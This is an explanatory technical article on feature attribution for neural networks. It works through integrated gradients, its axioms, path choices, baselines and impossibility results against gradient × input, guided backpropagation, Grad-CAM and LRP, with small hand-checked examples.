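# Integrated gradients compared with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

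## What an attribution measures, and where a plain gradient fails

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for how much it contributed to that output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, a picture with the same shape as the input in which colour shows the score. According to *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), red usually marks features that push the output up and blue marks features that push it down.

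*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave integrated gradients, an attribution method, its standard form. The method averages the network's derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is a reference input that represents an absence of information, such as a black image. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce heatmaps with less computation. The plain derivative of the output with respect to each feature is simpler than any of these, and its failures explain much of what the other methods are designed to do.

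### One output, one backward pass

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over its input. Each kernel produces one channel of the layer's output, a grid of activations called a feature map, with high values wherever the input matches the kernel's pattern. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer of a classifier gives one number per class, the logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

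An attribution is computed for one chosen output, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has one heatmap for "dog" and a different one for "cat". The output is usually the class's logit, because its probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the logit for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when they searched for the image that a network would score highest for a class.

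In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) give another reason to attribute the logit rather than the probability. Suppose a model adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and the first input gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, although the first adds as much to the sum as before. Attributing the sum itself gives each input a score of 100. However, a feature that raises every class's logit equally also gets credit, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each last-layer weight its average over the classes.

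The derivatives come from a backward pass. The computation starts with the value 1 at the chosen logit and works down through the layers, multiplying by each layer's own derivative, as the chain rule of calculus requires. Simonyan and colleagues write out the rules:

- At a ReLU, the signal goes through unchanged if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, and becomes 0 otherwise.
- At a convolution, the layer convolves the signal with the same kernel, flipped.
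- At a max-pooling layer, the whole signal goes to the position that held the largest value.

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all features. For their saliency maps, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's colour channels, which discards the sign. Guided backpropagation and LRP also work backward from the output, but they are forms of modified backpropagation, which replaces the chain rule with another rule at some layers.

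### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if a feature changed slightly. A contribution is how much the feature's actual value added to the output, compared with the feature's absence. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor has put in $100,000 as x1 and $1,000 as x2, the capital comes to $115,000, of which x1 contributed $105,000 and x2 contributed $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000.) The feature x2 therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and x1 ranks higher by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

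The same gap appears in images. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph in which yellow flowers cover part of a rooster. Sensitivity is high on the flowers because changing those pixels could restore the covered part of the bird and raise the score. However, the evidence for a rooster is its red comb and wattle, not the flowers. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, similarly explain that sensitivity in a car detector shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

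Recent evidence suggests that sensitivity and attribution can be almost unrelated. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and compared several methods' scores over 500 states of the system. The correlation between signed sensitivities and the scores of methods that weight the derivative by the input was between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised it to at most 0.35. The system has only three variables, so the exact correlations may not carry over to image classifiers.

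In the investment model, the contribution is the derivative times the value. The same calculation can be applied to any network, where it is called gradient × input. It multiplies each feature's value by the output's derivative with respect to that feature. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it in their 2016 paper as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Gradient × input therefore also has a baseline, fixed at zero, though the user never chooses it.

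### Saturation

On a nonlinear function, both the derivative and gradient × input can miss a feature completely. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. At x = 0 the ReLU outputs 1, so f is 0. As x increases, f rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1. Beyond that point the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1. Moving from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output by 1, entirely because of x. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient × input, because f is saturated, meaning that it is flat near the input.

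Removing features one at a time can miss their contribution, just as the gradient can. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and is flat beyond that. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output at 1, because the other input still brings the sum to 1.

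Full-size networks saturate as well. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, on thirty random photographs, each brightened gradually from black to its normal intensity. The probability of the top class flattened out for every photograph, usually at about a fifth of normal intensity. The logits flattened too, so the softmax cannot be the whole cause. In another image, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938, most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966.

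That result comes from a single image and an old network, but a later controlled test supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) used sequence-processing networks with hand-set weights and adjustable saturation. Integrated gradients was much less affected by saturation than gradient × input, although its scores also shifted.

### A network small enough to check by hand

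Saturation makes gradient × input too small. It can also be too large, as a two-input network from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper shows:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), the inner ReLUs output 3 and 1. The outer ReLU receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the network's output is 1. The backward pass starts at the output and works down to the inputs:

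| Quantity | Value at (3, 1) | Derivative of the output with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the outer ReLU | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1) | 3 | 1 |
| ReLU(x2) | 1 | −1 |
| x1 | 3 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 |

All three ReLUs receive positive inputs, so none of them blocks the signal, and the only sign change comes from the minus in front of ReLU(x2). The gradient is therefore (1, −1), and gradient × input is (3, −1), which sums to 2. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at this input, so the sum is twice the actual change.

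The discrepancy comes from the bias. The network computes 3 − 1 − 1, where the middle term is a constant, and gradient × input assigns scores only to the 3 and the last −1. Without the constant, the network would be ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)), its output at (3, 1) would be 2, and the same scores would sum to that output. Montavon and colleagues give the general rule that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input always sums to the output, because scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor.

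The bias also explains why 3 is too much for x1. If x2 stays at 1 and x1 falls from 3, the output reaches 0 when x1 reaches 2, then stays there. Setting x1 to 0 therefore lowers the output by only 1, whereas gradient × input applies the slope of 1 to all three units. The scores for x1 and x2 also jump from 0 to roughly 2 and −1 as x1 rises past 2, although the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same jump in a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As the input rises past 10, its score jumps from 0 to just over 10, and the bias's score jumps from 0 to −10.

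In larger networks, the size of gradient × input's error depends on the network. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that if a model is smooth enough, any method meeting three common requirements equals gradient × input plus a remainder. One requirement is completeness, which means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. For a linear model, the remainder is zero. In the example network, where the ReLUs put kinks in the function, the error in the sum is as large as the output.

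### What "exact" can mean

Attribution for a linear model is little disputed. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats each weight times the feature's change from the baseline as the canonical attribution, and notes that nonlinear functions need a new definition. Integrated gradients is one such definition. If the integral is solved accurately, its scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, but other ways of dividing that change among the features have the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to x1, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the point more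 generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Even Higgs and colleagues, who knew the equations behind their data, built a separate reference for each family of methods, reasoning that no single true explanation exists.

Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LRP take less computation than integrated gradients, but they were designed with other aims. Guided backpropagation derives from the deconvolutional network of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which shows which input patterns activate a given feature map. Montavon and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation does not decompose the output. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map of where the evidence for a class lies. LRP does decompose the output. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear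 Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) pass the prediction back through the layers and require the relevance in every layer to sum to the same total, and they acknowledge that many decompositions meet this condition. One LRP rule reproduces gradient × input in ReLU networks, and on a linear model with a zero baseline both coincide with integrated gradients. In other cases, anyone who substitutes one of these methods for integrated gradients has to show that the approximation holds for the particular method, propagation rule and network.

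## How integrated gradients divides up a prediction

Gradient × input uses only the slope at the input, which is misleading whenever the slope changes along the path from zero to the input. Integrated gradients uses the average slope along that path, so a feature gets credit for a rise in the output even if the output has leveled off at the input.

### The formula

Let F be the chosen output of the network, x the input and x′ the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

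IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The variable t marks a position on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The point x′ + t(x − x′) is the baseline at t = 0 and the input at t = 1. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the photograph that brighten evenly from black to normal. The integral is the average, over all these points, of the derivative with respect to feature i. The factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input.

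For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope from 0 to 2 is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 2 × 1/2 = 1. This is the function's full rise, even though the gradient at 2 is 0. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, which saturates once two inputs sum to 1, each input has an average slope of 1/2 as both go from 0 to 1, and so gets a score of 0.5.

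For the example network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the points on the line are (3t, t). The outer ReLU receives 3t − 1 − t = 2t − 1, which is negative until t reaches 1/2. Up to that point the gradient is (0, 0), and beyond it the gradient is (1, −1). The average slopes are 1/2 and −1/2, so

IG₁ = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

IG₂ = 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5

The scores sum to 1, which is the actual change in the output. Gradient × input gave each feature twice the score, because the network has its final slope on only half of the path.

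### Why the scores sum to the change in output

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus in four steps.

1. Let h(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)), the output at position t on the path. Then h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x).
2. By the fundamental theorem, h(1) − h(0) = ∫₀¹ h′(t) dt.
3. As t increases, feature i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, h′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at the current point.
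4. Integrating that sum one feature at a time gives F(x) − F(x′) = IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ.

In the example, h(t) = ReLU(2t − 1). For t > 1/2, its slope is 2, the sum of a contribution of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2.

The second step needs care because a ReLU network has kinks where no derivative exists. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that F be continuous and differentiable "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptional points have no volume. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this isn't enough. For example, Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their steepness has an upper limit, and differentiable at almost every point of the path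 itself. Common networks meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second depends on the input and the baseline.

A path that runs along a kink breaks the second condition. The function max(x1, x2) has a kink wherever x1 = x2, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely along it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats integrated gradients as undefined here, but software still returns scores. If a programmer writes the function as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and the software uses the common convention that a ReLU's derivative at zero is 0, the scores are (0, 1). With x1 and x2 swapped in the code, they are (1, 0). Both pairs sum to 1, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem. Similar ties can occur in max-pooling layers over a uniformly coloured part of an image, where neighbouring positions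 hold equal values.

Completeness is most useful when the output's numerical value matters, not just the ranking of classes. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. They also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. These percentages make sense only because the attributions add up to a known total. In practice they add up only approximately, because the integral is computed as a finite sum.

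### The same function in a different network

The appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues' paper pairs the example network with a second one:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The network g subtracts 1 inside the first ReLU instead of after it. If x1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 and ReLU(x1 − 1) both equal x1 − 1, so f and g agree. If x1 is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is negative in f and zero or negative in g, so both networks output 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function, although their internal values differ.

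Along the path (3t, t), the outer ReLU of g receives −t until t = 1/3, because the first inner ReLU is still off. It then receives 2t − 1, which turns positive at t = 1/2. From there on the gradient is (1, −1), as it is for f, and the scores are again (1.5, −0.5). The scores must match because integrated gradients uses only derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, which depend only on the function and not on how its layers are arranged. LRP and DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) give f and g different scores.

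Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending, for example, on the random starting values. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that this difference shouldn't change the attributions. Someone studying the network's internal mechanism might disagree, since two networks that compute the same function can work differently inside.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they didn't trust experiments to settle which method is best. Every empirical test they could think of confused three possible causes of a bad result: the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. They list these properties:

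- Sensitivity (a): if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity (b), also known as "dummy": a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
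- Completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Integrated gradients has all six properties wherever the integral exists. Linearity and sensitivity (b) hold because derivatives and integrals have the same properties. Symmetry preservation holds because two interchangeable features with equal values at the baseline and at the input stay equal along the straight line between them, so their derivatives match at each point.

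For integrated gradients, sensitivity (a) follows from completeness. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input has a distance of zero and therefore a score of zero, so if only one feature differs, its score equals the whole change in the prediction. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this argument doesn't hold for every complete method, because some give non-zero scores to features that haven't changed. Sensitivity (a) is also a weak condition by itself. A photograph usually differs from a black image in thousands of pixels, so the axiom doesn't directly constrain its heatmap.

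### Cost sharing and other paths

Economists had studied the same problem when working out how to share costs. The function is the cost of a joint project, the features are the participants' demands, and the attributions are their shares of the bill. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same as Aumann and Shapley's 1974 method, which charges each participant, per unit of demand, the average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero.

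The straight line is one path among many. A path method moves the input from x′ to x along any curve γ(t) and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

The only difference from integrated gradients is that a feature's speed γᵢ′(t) may vary, so it moves inside the integral. The proof of completeness works as before. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once someone has fixed a smooth path, a set of axioms leaves this integral as the only possible rule. The path itself remains a free choice, and the scores depend on it heavily, as three paths through the example network show:

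| Path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If x1 changes first, the output rises to 2, and changing x2 then lowers it to 1. If x2 changes first, the output stays at 0, so x2 scores 0, and changing x1 then raises the output to 1. The Shapley-Shubik method averages each variable's scores over all such orders. Here the averages are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, which happen to match integrated gradients.

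A 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman shows that a cost-sharing method has completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) exactly when it is a path method, or a weighted average of path methods, that uses monotone paths. A path is monotone if each feature moves in only one direction along it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to neural networks and stated that path methods are the only attribution methods with implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness.

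Lundstrom and colleagues show that this step fails. Friedman's theorem applies to costs that are zero when demand is zero, vary smoothly and never fall as demand rises, and to shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. Their counterexample is F = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), using a path that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first stretch, x1 raises it to 1 on the second, and x2 brings it back to 0 on the third, so the scores are (1, −1). This method has all four properties. But between 0 and 1 the product never falls when either feature rises, so neither a monotone path nor an average of monotone paths can give a negative score here.

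Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving features from their baseline values toward their input values never lowers the output, no feature may get a negative score. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and this axiom are the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds to the network a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's contribution. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks. The axiom is easy to accept because a negative score for a feature that can only raise the output would be hard to interpret.

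### Whether the straight line is the only choice

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and state a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the idea with the function x1·x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the unit square, with x1 on the horizontal axis, the score of x1 is the area below the path and the score of x2 is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature 1/2. A curve that runs below the diagonal gives x2 a higher score than x1, although the function treats the two alike.

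However, the axiom applies only to pairs of features that have equal baseline values and equal input values. For other pairs the path may bend without breaking it, and Lerma and Lucas construct a path that does so. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler one, on which the position of feature i at time t is

x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Two features that start at the same value and end at the same value still move together, so symmetry holds. In the example network, the features travel distances of 3 and 1, and the formula gives the path (3t⁹, t), so x1 changes mostly near the end. The output stays at 0 until t is about 0.953, and the scores are about 1.05 and −0.05. The straight line also preserves symmetry, but its scores are 1.5 and −0.5, though both pairs sum to 1.

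Lerma and Lucas call their own path artificial and see no reason to use it instead of the straight line. But proving that integrated gradients is unique requires a further condition to exclude such paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four characterizations, each a set of conditions that only integrated gradients meets.

The first stays within monotone path methods and adds affine scale invariance to symmetry preservation. If someone converts a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the scores must not change. The path must therefore have the same shape, apart from stretching, for every baseline and input. Symmetry preservation requires that shape to be the diagonal when all features go from 0 to 1, so the path is a straight line for any baseline and input. The path (3t⁹, t) fails because its exponents depend on the units.

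The second covers attribution methods in general and combines linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity with proportionality. Proportionality requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value. That makes sense if the features are dollar contributions to a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning.

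The third relies on symmetric monotonicity. If one model's output is never steeper in feature i than another model's output is in feature j, anywhere between the baseline and the input, then the score of i divided by its change from baseline to input must not exceed the same ratio for j. For smooth functions, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this condition together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). A modified version of this result covers ReLU networks.

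The fourth starts from products of powers. With baseline (0, 0) and both features at 2, the product x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 equals 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients divides this output in proportion to the exponents, giving x1 a share of 100/101 and x2 a share of 1/101. The Shapley value, the general form of the Shapley-Shubik calculation, gives each feature half. If a method divides all such products in proportion to their exponents, and its scores for a function are the limit of its scores for the function's polynomial approximations, then it is the same as integrated gradients on every function that such polynomials can represent.

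These proofs establish the uniqueness claim only for readers who accept the added axioms, each of which is easier to reject than completeness or sensitivity (b). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and they treat the added axioms as descriptions of the settings in which integrated gradients is the right choice.

### What the axioms leave open

Integrated gradients and Shapley-Shubik can still divide the same prediction differently. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley-Shubik gives (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients follows the straight line (t, 3t), where x1 is always the smaller input, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout. Shapley-Shubik averages over the two orders in which the inputs can move. In each order, the minimum stays at 0 until the second input moves, so that input gets the whole rise, and each input averages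 half.

Both answers are complete, and both methods also have the other five properties. The theorem that singles out the straight line doesn't exclude Shapley-Shubik, because that method averages several paths. One can defend (1, 0) because x1 is the bottleneck and small changes to x2 have no effect, or (1/2, 1/2) because the output would be 0 if either feature were missing. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Two numbers can't express that the rise needs both features together, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead.

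Integrated gradients is also unstable on the same function. At (1, 1.01) it gives (1, 0). At (1, 0.99) it gives (0, 0.99), because x2 is now the smaller feature. A tiny change in x2 has moved all the credit from x1 to x2, although the output has barely changed. Shapley-Shubik stays close to (1/2, 1/2) at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or max functions there may be no limit on how fast integrated gradients changes with the input. There is a limit if the network's gradient varies smoothly.

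Completeness also constrains only the sum of the scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) objects that a method can give one feature a large positive score and another a large negative one, and still have the right sum. Scores of 1,001.5 and −1,000.5 for the example network would also be complete. The paper proposes a further axiom, "No-Cancellation Completeness", about the sum of the scores' absolute values. But opposite signs aren't always an artefact. In the example network, x2 lowers the output, and an explanation without a negative score would hide that.

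Other critics think that the axioms demand too much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that completeness and sensitivity (b) are enough to determine the attributions for any function that depends on a single feature, giving that feature the whole change in output and all others zero. Its alternative keeps only linearity. It starts from attributions for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then extends them to more complex models by treating those models as sums of such functions.

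Integrated gradients can assign importance to a feature that, on its own, is statistically unrelated to the quantity being predicted. Suppose a sensor x1 records a signal plus noise, and a second sensor x2 records only the noise. The best estimate of the signal is x1 − x2. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 1, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −1, even though x2 by itself is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values among the methods that systematically assign importance to suppressors. For integrated gradients this is unavoidable, because only one set of scores for x1 − x2 satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). The scores correctly describe the model, which does subtract x2, but a doctor or scientist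 would be wrong to read x2's score as evidence that x2 is related to the signal.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing when its scores are used to infer how a model behaves. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

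Three functions of one feature are enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2:

| Function | Change in output from 0 to 2 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x − ReLU(2x − 3) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With only one feature, every complete method must give it a score of 1 in all three cases. A user who sees that score can't tell whether a small increase in x would raise the output, leave it unchanged or lower it. The problem remains with more features. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, the axioms make each score depend only on the values of that feature's function at the end points, whatever its shape in between.

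The theorem treats the user's inference as a test between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that the output rises with a feature near the input, or that it doesn't. For any rule the user applies to the attributions, the rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses sum to at most 1 in the worst case over the models in the class, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour farther away. This holds for piecewise-linear functions with enough pieces but not for linear functions. The second is that the comparison with the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, since otherwise the attribution would itself measure a local change.

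Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two common uses of attributions. One is algorithmic recourse, where someone wants to know which change would alter a decision, such as the refusal of a loan. The other is the search for spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the model reacts to something irrelevant, such as a watermark. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. One extra evaluation at x = 2.1 is enough to tell the three functions above apart. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, also distinguishes them correctly.

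The score of 1 is still correct, because moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1 in all three functions, and integrated gradients measures that contribution. The theorem is about sensitivity near the input, which is a different quantity, as the two rankings in the investment model showed. This is the best defence of the method, but it means accepting that the method doesn't answer questions about recourse, or similar questions about what would happen if a feature changed a little.

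A worst-case theorem also doesn't show how often trained networks behave like the worst case. If a network is close to linear between the baseline and the input, dividing a feature's score by its change from the baseline value gives roughly the local slope. But gradient × input would then do almost as well with a single backward pass, so near-linearity gives little reason to prefer integrated gradients.

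Attributions can still suggest hypotheses to check against other evidence. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a second chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically, whatever their neighbours were.

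## Choosing the baseline and the path

In the example network, moving x1 before x2 gave scores of (2, −1), and moving x2 first gave (1, 0). Changing the baseline also changes the scores, even if the path stays straight. Completeness holds whichever baseline and path the user picks, so it can't help with the choice. The network f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) outputs 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at each of the baselines below, so every row sums to 1:

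| Baseline, with a straight path to (3, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

From the baseline (1, 1), x2 stays constant, so its score is 0. x1 rises by 2, and the output has a slope of 1 with respect to x1 over the second half of the path, so x1 scores 2 × 1/2 = 1. From the baseline (0, 3), the input to the outer ReLU is 5t − 4, which is positive only on the last fifth of the path. There the output has a slope of 1 with respect to x1 and −1 with respect to x2. Since x1 rises by 3 and x2 falls by 2 over the whole path, x1 scores 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and x2 scores (−2) × (−1/5) = 0.4.

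The score of x2 changes sign because an x2 of 1 lowers the output compared with an x2 of 0, but raises it compared with an x2 of 3. Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline, or if they present scores that depend on it as canonical. Higgs and colleagues see an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because researchers then have to specify the question they are asking.

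Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the network's output is near zero, so that the attribution scores add up to approximately the network's output for the input being explained. All three baselines in the table meet this condition, so it can't settle the choice between them. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, would meet the first condition but could leave traces of the microscope in the heatmap of an elephant.

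### Features that match the baseline

Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so it can miss features that the network relies on. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black baseline, the black parts of the whale score zero. With a baseline of any other uniform colour, the parts of the image in that colour score zero.

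An all-zeros baseline can be just as misleading for a table of medical data. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, integrated gradients gives that feature an attribution of zero because its value matches the baseline, even though such a level would be fatal.

This behaviour is partly intended, since an absent feature shouldn't get credit for the output. But a black pixel can be either empty background or part of a black object, and the baseline doesn't distinguish between them.

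### When zero stops meaning black

A baseline of zeros also depends on how the data are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network whose first-layer biases compensate for the shift. The two networks give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images.

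With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients produced different heatmaps for the two networks. In the second encoding, black is −1 and white is 0, so the zero baseline is a white image. When Kindermans and colleagues filled the baseline with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings, the heatmaps matched. The same shift in the example network turns the input (3, 1) into (2, 0), and a baseline of zeros then corresponds to (1, 1) in the original encoding. The scores change from (1.5, −0.5) to (1, 0), although the network's behaviour hasn't changed.

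The lowest-value rule also has a weakness. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases, the pattern appeared in the heatmap for every integrated-gradients baseline they tried.

These failures disappear if the user transforms the baseline in the same way as the input. The difference x − x′ and the gradients along the path then stay the same, so the scores do too. The experiment mainly shows the risk of defining a baseline by its numbers instead of by what it represents. For example, many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing an image to the network, so an array of zeros then represents a uniform image of the average colour.

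### Baselines for images

Black is the most common baseline. It is a valid image, it needs only one path, and image classifiers usually give it a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also found that it can show edges more cleanly than a noise baseline. However, it hides dark objects and favours bright ones. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) includes a photograph of a baboon for which a black baseline produces a heatmap that emphasises light areas. Using a greyscale copy of the photograph as the baseline shifts the emphasis to the animal's pink face and bottom, because the path then adds only colour.

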